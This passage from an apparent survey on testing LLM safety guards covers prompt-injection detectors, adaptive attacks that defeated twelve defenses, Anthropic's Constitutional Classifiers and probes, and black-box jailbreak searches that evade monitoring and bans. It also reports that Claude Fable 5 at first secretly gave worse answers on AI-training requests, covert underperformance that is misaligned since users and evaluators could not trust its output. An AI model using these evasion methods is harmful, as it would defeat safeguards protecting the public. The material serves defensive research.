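Checking suffixes of up to 20 tokens takes only 21 runs of the filter. If the attacker can scatter added tokens anywhere in the prompt, the procedure has to try every combination, which comes to 768,212 versions for a prompt of 30 tokens with up to six added. With the small classifier, this kind of check took 28 seconds per prompt on average.

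Kumar's team therefore tested faster versions that lack the guarantee. One, which checks a random 30% of the shortened prompts, caught more than 90% of GCG attacks. But the team computed those attacks against the filter alone, without the erasing step. The same test design made the image defenses of 2016 and 2017 look strong.

Erase-and-check does not cover attacks that rewrite the request instead of adding to it, because erasing text cannot recover the original wording. It also inherits all of its filter's mistakes.

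### Small trained detectors

Most guards that developers can download are small classifiers trained to recognize attacks. Meta's PromptGuard, Protect AI's detector, and PIGuard all score how likely a piece of text is to contain an attack, and a threshold turns the score into "benign" or "malicious". These classifiers resemble the detectors for adversarial images, except that they learn from examples of attacks.

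PIGuard has the best-documented training because its designers released their training data and the other designers have not. Li and Liu (2024), who introduced it as *InjecGuard*, combined 20 public datasets into 61,089 harmless texts and 15,666 prompt injections. They used these to train DeBERTa, a language model small enough to check a prompt in about 15 milliseconds.

Li and Liu found that many detectors had learned to react to single words, so harmless sentences containing "ignore", for example, often triggered them. To correct this in PIGuard, they ran each token in the detector's vocabulary through it separately and noted which ones it flagged. They then had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless texts containing those tokens and retrained the detector from scratch.

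| Detector | Attacks flagged | Ordinary harmless text accepted | Harmless text with trigger words accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard, first version | 97.1% | 26.8% | 0.9% |
| Protect AI, version 2 | 48.6% | 86.2% | 56.6% |
| PIGuard | 77.4% | 85.7% | 87.3% |

PromptGuard caught nearly every attack mainly because it flagged nearly everything. The last column probably overstates PIGuard's performance, because Li and Liu used the same model to write both the test sentences and the extra training texts. All these figures come from static test sets.

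### Twelve defenses under adaptive attack

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, a group that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published adaptive attacks on twelve defenses. All their attacks follow the same loop: propose a prompt, score the result, keep the most promising attempts and use them to make new ones. They carried out this loop in four ways:

- **Gradient search** works much like GCG. The team found it unreliable on text and used it against only one defense.
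- **Reinforcement learning** trains an attacking language model. The model gets five tries per session, and the training rewards whatever came closest to working.
- **Evolutionary search** keeps a pool of attempts. One language model writes variations on them and another rates the results from 1 to 10, for up to 800 queries.
- **Human red teaming** took the form of an online contest with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes.

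The team chose the methods they expected to work best against each defense. The next table shows the result of an automated attack on each of the eight defenses that are not stand-alone detectors.

| Defense | How it works | Automated attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text that the model should trust | Evolutionary | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Evolutionary | 95% |
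| RPO | Adds a defensive text found by optimization | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on prompt injections | Reinforcement learning | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on prompt injections | Evolutionary | 96% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input distracts a model from repeating a secret key | Reinforcement learning | Every case tested |
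| MELON | Looks for suspicious actions in a second, hidden run | Evolutionary | 95% |

Most of these defenses had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The twelve do not include a perplexity filter, a paraphraser or a smoothing defense, but the automated attacks mostly produced fluent text, which those defenses handle worst.

The team tested the four detectors on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark in which an AI agent uses tools such as email and a calendar. After each attempt, the evolutionary search received the detector's score and decision. The next table gives the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent. Model Armor is a commercial guard from Google.

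| Detector | User tasks completed | Success of a fixed attack | Success of evolutionary search | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

PromptGuard and Model Armor barely reduced the success of even the fixed attack, a template included with the benchmark. PIGuard blocked that attack completely and was the hardest to beat, but the agent completed only about half as many user tasks with it in place. Nasr's team doubt that its remaining robustness would survive tuning it to an acceptable false-positive rate. Many successful injections looked like routine office notes, so a detector that flagged them would also flag many real notes.

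The choice of agent can hide a guard's weaknesses. The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without a guard, so a static test on that model would make any guard look perfect. Evolutionary search succeeded in 75% of scenarios without a guard, 75% with PromptGuard and 49% with PIGuard.

Like MagNet before it, MELON relies on a secret, and secrecy protected neither defense. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by an instruction to summarize what the tools returned. If both runs attempt the same action, the action probably came from hidden instructions and not from the user. With Llama 3.3 as the agent, an attacking model searching for successful injections had a 76% success rate without any information about MELON. Once it had the paper and the code, it found injections that took effect only in the normal run, and its success rate rose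 to 95%.

The team compared people with an evolutionary search on 29 scenarios that both had attempted. The search succeeded in 69% of them, while at least one person succeeded in every one. The comparison favors the humans, because usually several hundred people tried each scenario and the search ran only once. The best participant succeeded in 75%. Two others who tried all 29 did worse than the search.

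### Objections to the 2025 results

A real attacker rarely sees a guard's score. Jain and colleagues argued in 2023 that white-box robustness is too strict a standard for language models, since companies can keep their filters secret. But anyone can download PromptGuard, PIGuard or the Protect AI detector and get scores from their own copy. The contest participants saw no scores and did not know whether a defense was in place, yet they produced hundreds of successful attacks on systems with detectors. But they could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, which many real attackers cannot.

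*CoER* (2026) measured how much feedback helps an attacking model that gets at most three injections per task. Against an undefended agent, the attacker succeeded 38.75% of the time when it could see the results of earlier attempts and 29.57% of the time, about three-quarters as often, when it could not. The feedback described the agent's behavior, not a detector's score, so seeing scores may help an attacker by a different amount.

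Nasr and colleagues warn against comparing success rates across the twelve defenses, because the benchmarks and goals differ. The success rate per attempt is even less informative. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, 23.8% of contest submissions succeeded with PromptGuard in place and 9.3% without it. PromptGuard is unlikely to have helped the attackers, so the difference probably reflects who took part and how hard they tried.

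The study also left out defenses such as CaMeL, in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted data. Such defenses suit only some tasks, but they would have been certain to stop the attacks in most of the chosen scenarios, so the results do not show that every defense against prompt injection fails. Nasr's team still considers detectors useful as one layer of protection because they are easy to add and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

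In an earlier study from 2025, Zhan and colleagues also bypassed all eight prompt-injection defenses they tested, with success rates above 50%, according to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026).

### Guard tests in 2026

Several guard evaluations from 2026 include adaptive attacks, but others still use static tests. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), which tests PromptGuard 2 and a Protect AI detector among others, draws its attacks from a fixed set and leaves adaptive attackers to future work. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, combined 15 defenses and tested them with existing attacks, allowing 5 to 80 queries per harmful goal. They found that no single defense was best and that good combinations worked much better. They did not design new attacks for those combinations, so the benefit may shrink against an attacker who does.

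Some tests adapt the attack to the language model but not to the guard. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) evaluates detectors that read a model's internal signals. It strengthens some attacks until they work on the model, but the attacker never sees the detector's scores. For the model Qwen, this strengthening changed only 53 of the 2,000 attacks. Researchers tested image defenses in a similar way in 2016 and 2017. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SelfGrader*, report good results against adaptive jailbreaks in which the attacker uses earlier responses to refine each prompt over a limited number of rounds.

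Stronger tests let the attacker adapt to the guard. *AgentWatcher* (2026) gives an attacking model the responses of both the agent and its monitor, and searches for text that defeats both at once. The attacker in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) receives a description of the defense and a scored history of its own attempts. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for agents that browse the web, cites Nasr's study as a reason to add an adaptive test to its static one. In the adaptive test, one model works out why an injection failed and another revises it.

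One type of filter withstood a large adaptive test. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that tried to extract secrets from a model over hundreds of rounds. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter written in ordinary program code, which checked each response before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. The defender knew exactly which secrets to protect, so the filter's task was much easier than recognizing harmful advice in general.

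Defenses that restrict an agent's actions, including CaMeL, might also resist adaptive attacks. But *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), which proposes a test for these defenses, noted in June that nobody yet knew how they would perform against a strong one.

An attacker's success also depends on how many queries it can send. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) tested models without separate guards, using Google's Gemini 4 Argon as the strongest attacker. The most robust model, also Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could send 150 queries and 66% at the full budget. An adaptive test that stops after a few dozen queries can therefore miss many attacks that a more persistent attacker would find.

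## 2025 to 2026: classifiers around frontier models

Anthropic has tested its main guard, Constitutional Classifiers, by paying people to attack it for thousands of hours. It published the first version in January 2025 and a successor that needs much less computation a year later. Both protect Claude, the company's language model, against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. By mid-2026, Anthropic's classifiers also covered cyberattacks. In November 2026, the company said it had paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones, until its classifiers improved.

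### From written rules to a classifier

Detectors such as PIGuard learn from collections of known attacks. Sharma and colleagues instead started from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules for what to block and what to allow. The rules on chemical weapons, for example, forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals and allow explanations of high-school chemistry. The allowed categories keep the classifier from treating every chemistry question as dangerous.

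The team turned the rules into training data in four steps:

1. A language model without safety training writes questions for each rule, along with harmful and harmless answers.
2. Another model removes any refusals that slipped in.
3. Programs vary these texts by translating them, paraphrasing them or adding known jailbreaks.
4. A language model that has descriptions of existing jailbreaks writes new ones.

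The team also added ordinary harmless questions to keep false positives down. They can cover a new danger by rewriting the rules and generating new data, without waiting for real attacks.

The data trains two classifiers. The input classifier reads the user's prompt, and the output classifier reads the model's answer. Chatbots display an answer while they are still writing it, so the output classifier can't wait for the end. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if that probability passes a threshold. Training minimizes

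L = λ · L_NTP + Σₜ BCE(y, pₜ).

Here y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if not, and pₜ is the estimate after t tokens. Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is large when the estimate is confident and wrong. L_NTP is the usual next-token prediction loss, which helps the network keep its general knowledge of language, and λ is the weight on this loss.

Once the system has stopped an answer it cannot resume, so the highest estimate so far decides the outcome. Training therefore moves gradually from the current estimate to the highest one:

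pₜ = (1 − ω) · σ(zₜ) + ω · max over s ≤ t of σ(zₛ).

The function σ turns the classifier's raw score z into a probability, and ω rises from 0 to 1 during training. Using the maximum from the start could make training unstable, because only one token in each answer would supply a gradient.

### The first human test

Sharma's team concentrated on universal jailbreaks because they had in mind an attacker without scientific training who wants to build a weapon. Such a person needs detailed answers to many questions and can't tell which answers are wrong, so a jailbreak that works on only one question is of little use to them.

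Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype guard, and about 183 actively participated. They tried to get ten weapons-related questions answered and could earn up to $15,000 for a report. The team told them how the guard was designed and which of their answers had passed, so they could adapt their attacks, but they had no access to the classifiers' parameters or gradients.

A language model graded each answer against a list of key facts from an unguarded model's answers. An answer passed if it scored at least half as high as the unguarded model's answers. None of the 113 submitted reports passed on all ten questions. When the team required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report passed on more than five questions, and no participant passed on more than six across all their reports.

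The team estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The advertised figure of "over 3,000 hours" is the low end of that range. The estimate relies partly on participants' self-reported hours.

The claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak depends on the threshold for success. At half detail, nine reports passed on at least seven of the ten questions. Sharma's team argue that many of these exploited the grading. Some participants reworded a question until it was no longer clearly harmful, and others got very long answers that scored points through length. This probably explains part of the result, but the team acknowledge that their grading can err in both directions.

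One report seemed to succeed on every question because a programming error let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. The team did not count this as a classifier failure, which is reasonable in a study of classifiers, but a real attacker would have gained just as much from the error.

Sharma's team also used a simple model to estimate how much partial success would help an attacker. They treat a weapons project as N steps and, based on their best participant, assume a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers to all of them is 0.6ᴺ, or about 0.6% for ten steps. The paper presents this only as an illustration. A jailbreak that works on one step may well work on the next, which would raise the chance of getting all ten answers, up to 60% in the extreme case.

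The most serious limitation is that the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website. That rate is too high for a public service, and such strictness gives a guard a large advantage in a robustness test.

### A usable version and a static test

Sharma's team then built a version with far fewer false positives, this time only for chemical weapons. They expanded the list of harmless categories, reset the thresholds and used a smaller language model as the classifier. To test it, they combined known jailbreaks, new ones from their staff and ways of disguising text. They kept only the attempts that worked on a model without safety training, and set aside 5,681 that used methods absent from the training data.

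The classifiers cut the success rate of these attempts against Claude from 86% to under 5%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. They also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

This is a static test set, although a better one than most. Some of the attempts were meant to get past classifiers, but nobody developed them by trial and error against this version. The team also used their jailbreak collection to choose the thresholds, which may make the result look slightly better than it should. The demanding human test in the January 2025 paper was therefore of a guard that was too strict to use, and the practical guard was tested only on a static set.

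A public challenge the following month came closer to combining the two. Anthropic put a newer version online for about a week and invited anyone to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Four participants passed all eight levels, and Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak.

### Judging the whole exchange

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Sharma and colleagues, January 2026) begins with further attacks on the original design. Neither of that design's two classifiers received both the prompt and the answer, so they could miss pairs that looked harmless separately but were harmful together. The new exchange classifier processes the prompt first, then evaluates each part of the answer in the context of the prompt.

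This required no special training, because the team's existing input classifiers also worked well on whole exchanges. The change increased the guard's compute by about 50%, since a larger language model now had to process the answers as well as the prompts.

They reduced the added computation with a cascade. A small classifier checks every exchange and passes anything suspicious to a larger one, which blocks it or lets it through. A false alarm at the first stage uses some computation but does not bother the user, so the small classifier can raise many of them. It was about a third the size of the larger one and passed on about 10% of traffic. If checking everything with the larger classifier takes 1 unit of computation, the cascade takes about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, roughly three-quarters of it in the first stage.

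The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier. Much of that saving came from newer language models and faster software, since the updated second-stage classifier by itself already used three times less.

### Probes on the model's internal activity

The final version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the guarded model has already computed. As a language model processes each token, every layer produces a list of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

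zₜ = w · ψₜ + b.

Here ψₜ contains the activations from all layers at token t, w holds the weights, and b is a constant. A high score zₜ means the exchange looks harmful at that point.

A probe takes almost no extra computation. In the 2026 paper's example, which uses Google's open Gemma 3 models, a probe on the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 operations per token. Running the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier needs about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many.

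Two changes to the training made the probe much more accurate. The first averages the scores over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd word cannot trigger the guard:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16.

The other change was to the training loss. Each training exchange has a single label, harmful or harmless, but a harmful exchange may begin innocently. If every token had the same weight, the probe would learn to give ordinary openings high scores. The team instead weighted the loss at each token in proportion to exp(z̄ₜ), where z̄ₜ is the average score. If that average is −3 during a harmless opening and +3 once the harmful part begins, the later tokens count e⁶, or about 400, times as much as the earlier ones, so the opening has little effect on training. In a harmless exchange, any passage with a mistakenly high score gets most of the weight, so training corrects it.

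The team tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red teaming, written by people whose work was not in the training data. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded. That was better than the small classifier and almost as good as the larger one, although the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions.

Combining the probe with the larger classifier worked better than using either alone, and better than combining the two classifiers, because the probe's mistakes overlapped less with the classifiers' mistakes. This is encouraging, since the detectors that Warren He's team combined in 2017 failed partly because they shared weaknesses. However, this was a static test, because nobody had designed these 7,000 exchanges to fool the probe.

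In the finished system, the probe monitors everything and passes about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier. The system then combines their scores:

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier.

### The red-team results

Participants attacked all four versions of the guard and had eight questions for each. The team counted a "high-risk vulnerability" when an attack got answers to at least six of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. The table also shows the share of real traffic each version refused and its compute use, scaled so that the original design is 100.

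| Guard | Model it protected | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per million queries | Traffic refused | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
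| Cascade with probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Four of the thirteen attacks on the original design got the model to answer all eight questions at half detail, and finding such an attack took 27 hours on average. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did the same, and it took 100 hours to find. Participants in the bounty program found no such attack on either cascade. They spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took its finder 30 hours.

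The final version uses about 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier and nearly 30 times less than the original pair. These savings are easy to verify from the design.

The new architecture accounts for little of the reported drop in refusals. Sharma and colleagues compare the final guard's refusal rate of 0.05%, or one query in 2,000, with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper, but their own rebuilt version of the original design refused only 0.073%. Both intermediate versions refused less than the final one. These rates include correct refusals as well as mistakes. Since harmful requests are rare, the final guard's false-positive rate should be at most about 0.05%.

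The evidence on robustness is weaker because so few vulnerabilities were found. If the original design and the exchange classifier were equally easy to break, about four of their fifteen vulnerabilities should have been in the exchange classifier, and chance alone would produce two or fewer about a quarter of the time. Chance would produce a gap as large as the one between the original and the final version about 15% of the time. Together, the three newer versions had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the original rate, and chance would produce a difference that large less than 5% of the time. The newer designs are therefore probably more robust than the original, but there is too little data to rank them against each other.

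Even these calculations assume that every query is an equal and independent attempt, and conditions differed between the test rounds. For both cascades, the team replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old ones to practice on, along with their grading lists. They also raised the top reward from $25,000 to $35,000 and paid more for universal attacks. These changes should have helped the attackers, so the newer guards may be better than the figures suggest.

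Other changes make the figures harder to interpret. In the later rounds, queries no longer used up participants' credits, so participants may have sent more careless ones. That would lower the number of vulnerabilities per query without making the guard any stronger. The team also counted only queries from people whom the classifiers had blocked more than 5% of the time, to exclude those using the free access for something else. The guard's blocking rate therefore partly determines which queries count.

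The guarded models differed too. The team do not think this mattered much, because the 2025 tests had shown that a system's robustness depends mainly on its classifiers.

According to a footnote in the 2026 paper, expert red-teamers outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks of the two-stage cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. The program's 569,000 queries had turned up none. Human test results therefore depend heavily on who takes part and what tools they have, and the lack of a universal jailbreak in the shorter test of the final version is only moderate evidence that none exists.

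### Other companies' guards

OpenAI also checks traffic in two stages, according to Sharma and colleagues, who cite the company's reports on ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. The first is a fast classifier that checks only the topic, such as whether a conversation concerns biology. If it does, a second check that uses more compute follows. Anthropic's first stage looks for signs of an attack. Filtering by topic is easier because it doesn't require working out what the user is trying to do. But it sends harmless biology questions to the second stage along with dangerous ones, and it may miss a request whose subject is well disguised.

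Nasr's team reached a 90% success rate against Google's Model Armor using prompt injections, so the result is weak evidence of how well a specialized filter would recognize questions about weapons.

### Fable 5 and the cost of caution

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of partners and Claude Fable 5, a version of the same model with more and much stricter safeguards, to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 passes certain questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. It also passes on some requests that could help a competitor copy Fable 5.

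A false positive inconveniences the user less when the question goes to a weaker model than when it is refused, because the user still gets an answer. This let Anthropic block a much wider range of requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block anyway. An attacker who gets slightly past the guard reaches only this band. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier release.

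Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* says the filters are almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model. At first, Anthropic also had Fable 5 give worse answers, without telling users, when they asked for help training advanced language models. Critics objected that nobody could reliably benchmark a model that might be secretly giving worse answers. Anthropic soon changed the system to switch openly to the weaker model instead.

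At the release, Anthropic reported that an external bounty program had found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. In another static test, one outside partner tried harmful cybersecurity requests with 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and Fable 5 complied with none. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had made progress toward a universal jailbreak in a short initial period of testing. This partial success is more informative than the failure of the 30 known jailbreaks, because the institute's testers were working against this particular guard.

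Three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls on both models. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Both sides accepted that the bypass worked but disagreed about how serious it was. Anthropic repeated the tasks with other models and found that several weaker ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. On this evidence, the bypass had reached the safety margin but exposed none of the abilities that made Fable 5 unusually dangerous. The bypass also doesn't contradict the claim that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. However, Anthropic ran the comparison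 itself and had a strong interest in getting its models back on sale.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and the government lifted the controls on June 30. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The 99% figure doesn't measure how well the classifier handles variations on the technique, which an adaptive attacker would try next. According to Anthropic, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce, tested the safeguards before and after the change and agreed that they were extremely strong.

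The company then began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft scores each one on four points:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models.
- **Breadth:** how many different harmful tasks it works for.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how much skill and how many attempts an attacker needs to turn it into a real attack.
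- **Discoverability:** how easily someone could find or obtain it.

The Amazon bypass would score low on the capability-gain criterion if Anthropic's comparison is right. A scale like this could keep a minor bypass from having the same consequences as a universal one, but the companies that help write it will also use it to score their own products.

Anthropic loosened the biology part of the guard in August. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company had first blocked almost all biology questions because the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's constitution with advice from experts, describing harmless uses in more detail, and retrained the classifier on new data. Biology questions then went to a weaker model about 85% less often, though requests that could serve either medicine or weapons, such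 as those about virology or toxicology, still went there.

The main practical advantage of written rules is that Anthropic could move the boundary without redesigning the guard. The company said it had checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests. A narrower safety margin makes evasion easier, however, and the announcement gives a figure for the drop in false alarms but none for resistance to jailbreaks.

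### The November 2026 pause

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes his explanation that Anthropic had found its misuse classifiers "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The pause will last until the classifiers improve and has already delayed some launches.

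In his statement, Amodei does not say which tests the classifiers fell short in, or by how much, but he does link the standard to the ability of the model they guard. If a new model can give an attacker much more help than the last one, each successful jailbreak does more damage. A classifier that blocks the same share of attacks as before may therefore no longer be adequate.

Separately from the release pause, Amodei announced in the same essay that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic wanted the extra time mainly to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had also limited employees'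 use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk of misuse depends on which safeguards developers build and how they test them. He proposes laws that would require testing, audits and outside evaluators who work inside AI companies. Anthropic has already given METR, SecureBio and Accenture access similar to an employee's. Such evaluators could in principle examine a guard much more closely than bounty participants, who see only its decisions.

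## How attacking a deployed guard differs from attacking an image classifier

In most tests of image defenses, the attacker had full access to the model but could change the picture only slightly. Someone attacking a company's guard can write whatever they like, but they usually see only whether the guard blocked it, and the company can monitor their attempts.

### Unlimited changes to the text

The perturbation budget for images is meant to keep the picture looking the same to a person. A jailbreak, by contrast, can be any length and share no words with the original request, as long as the model still gives the answer.

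The attacker has an advantage with text because no size limit covers every way of rewording a request, whereas randomized smoothing can cover every change to a picture up to a certain size. The defender's main advantage is that gradient searches, which work well on images, are slow and unreliable on text.

### What a disguise costs the attacker

An attack on an image classifier succeeds as soon as the label is wrong. A jailbreak also has to produce a correct and usable answer, and disguising a request can make the model worse at answering it. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, define this loss as

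jailbreak tax = (A₀ − A₁) / A₀.

A₀ is the model's accuracy without refusals or a jailbreak, and A₁ is its accuracy on the questions it answers when jailbroken. Few people can judge whether instructions for a weapon are correct, so Nikolić's team made models refuse harmless mathematics and biology questions and then jailbroke them. The jailbreak tax ranged from almost nothing to 92%, depending on the attack. Attacks that got answers equally often could have very different taxes.

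In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues measured how much accuracy a model loses under two attacks that split up a request and disguise the answer. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of the questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Under the two attacks it scored 32.3% and 49%, relative drops of 56% and 34%. The questions have four choices, so guessing would score about 25%, only slightly below the result under the first attack. The team still found the results worrying, because the gap between the two suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy even less.

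In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested five Claude models under 28 jailbreaks on five sets of biology and other science questions. The small Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, but Opus 4.6, when given the most time to think, lost only 7.7%.

Several things affect the size of the loss:

- **Decoding.** Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks put the request into a cipher. A model that can't read the cipher can't answer the question, and Opus 4.5 could read four ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not.
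- **Reasoning.** The average loss was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, which needs the most reasoning of the five tests, and 12.0% on the one that relies most on recall. With only five tests, this pattern is suggestive at best.
- **Length.** Jailbreaks that added more text generally cost more accuracy.
- **Changes to the question itself.** The strongest attack adds text that misleads the guard but leaves the question as it was. It cost Opus 4.6 just 2%.

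Making this last attack better at fooling the guard did not make the answers worse. So the defender can't assume that a stronger guard will force attackers to accept worse answers.

Nikolić's team had compared three sizes of Llama 3.1 and found no benefit from larger models. The two studies used different models and mostly different attacks, which may explain the disagreement. A more capable model can learn to read a cipher, but it may be no better at recovering a question that an attacking program has hidden in a misleading story.

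The attacker's need for a useful answer helps the defender, but how much depends on the model, the attack and the task. Zhu and colleagues recommend that a safety case, a developer's argument that a system is safe enough to release, should not rely on this advantage. Their evidence comes from one family of models and harmless multiple-choice questions, and most of the 28 jailbreaks don't get past current guards. In a preliminary test on a longer task in which the model acted as an agent, a few of the jailbreaks lowered Opus 4.6's performance by an average of 40%, so jailbreaks may still hinder long projects much more than single questions.

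### Hidden scores and watched queries

A company can keep its guard's weights and scores private, so that an attacker learns only whether each attempt was blocked. This slows an attack but doesn't make it impossible. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) announced an automated attack that needs only this information. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* describes a search for text that makes a guard misjudge a harmful question when placed before it. The search found universal jailbreaks of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers with about 660,000 queries, for $330, and of OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 with about 800,000 queries, for $210. Developing the method took months of expert work.

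An operator can look for such a search in its records. Researchers had already tried this with images, because a black-box attacker has to send many nearly identical pictures to learn how small changes affect the output. *Blacklight* (2020) computes short fingerprints for each picture and rejects any picture whose fingerprints are too similar to an earlier one's, whichever account sent it. In its original tests, it often detected an attack after a handful of queries and remained effective against various adaptive countermeasures.

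Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) then defeated it with a better adaptive attack in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*. An attacker learns from each rejection that two pictures were too alike. Their attack first uses rejections to measure how different its pictures need to be, then searches with pictures just different enough to pass. If the defense rejects one, the attack tries another.

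On CIFAR-10, this raised the success rate of one standard attack against Blacklight from 0% to 99%. The attack took about 1,500 queries on average, compared with about 900 against an undefended model. On ImageNet, the same attack succeeded every time and took about 10,600 queries. At the usual prices for image-recognition services, the defense added from under $1 to about $18 to the cost of an attack. A stricter similarity threshold raised Blacklight's false-positive rate from 0.2% to 0.9%, but every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time.

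Feng's team also tried Blacklight on text. It cut the success rate of an attack that swaps words for synonyms from 100% to 0%, but a simple version of the team's method brought the rate back to 78%.

Banning accounts did not work much better. Another image defense banned an account after about 50 similar queries, so the attackers spread their queries over several accounts, needing between 2 and 21 depending on the attack.

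The operator of a language-model guard is better placed to detect an attacker than the operator of an image classifier. UK AISI's search took over 400 times as many queries as the CIFAR-10 attack on Blacklight. The operator can also count blocked requests, which are better evidence of an attack than similar requests. Anthropic's 2026 guard refused about one request in 2,000, so an ordinary user would rarely be blocked more than once or twice. If half the queries in a search of 660,000 were blocked, and the company banned each account after 100 blocks, the attacker would need 3,300 accounts.

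UK AISI ran its search on accounts that were exempt from bans, so its results measure the classifiers, not the whole system. It recommends monitoring patterns across many requests, because improving the classifier alone may not be enough. How much such monitoring helps depends on how easily attackers can open accounts and how well the company can link them. Blacklight's history is a reason to test the monitoring with adaptive attacks too.

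Operators can also change a guard after an attack, whereas a published image defense usually stayed the same. Anthropic and OpenAI both developed countermeasures to UK AISI's attack. But a patch can't take back an answer the attacker has already received, and a patch that detects one jailbreak does not stop a search from finding another. Three months after UK AISI's announcement, Zhu's team reported that a single run of the search against Anthropic's deployed classifiers had produced 135 different pieces of misleading text. With text from this collection, 92% to 100% of test exchanges got past the latest classifier. That test used only 25 harmful questions and judged each exchange separately, so it too left out monitoring and bans.

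Hidden scores, monitoring and patches all help the defender as long as the attacker has to practice on the real system. Feng's team did not study attackers who practice on a copy and send only the finished attack, leaving monitoring almost nothing to detect.

### Keys and unpublished designs

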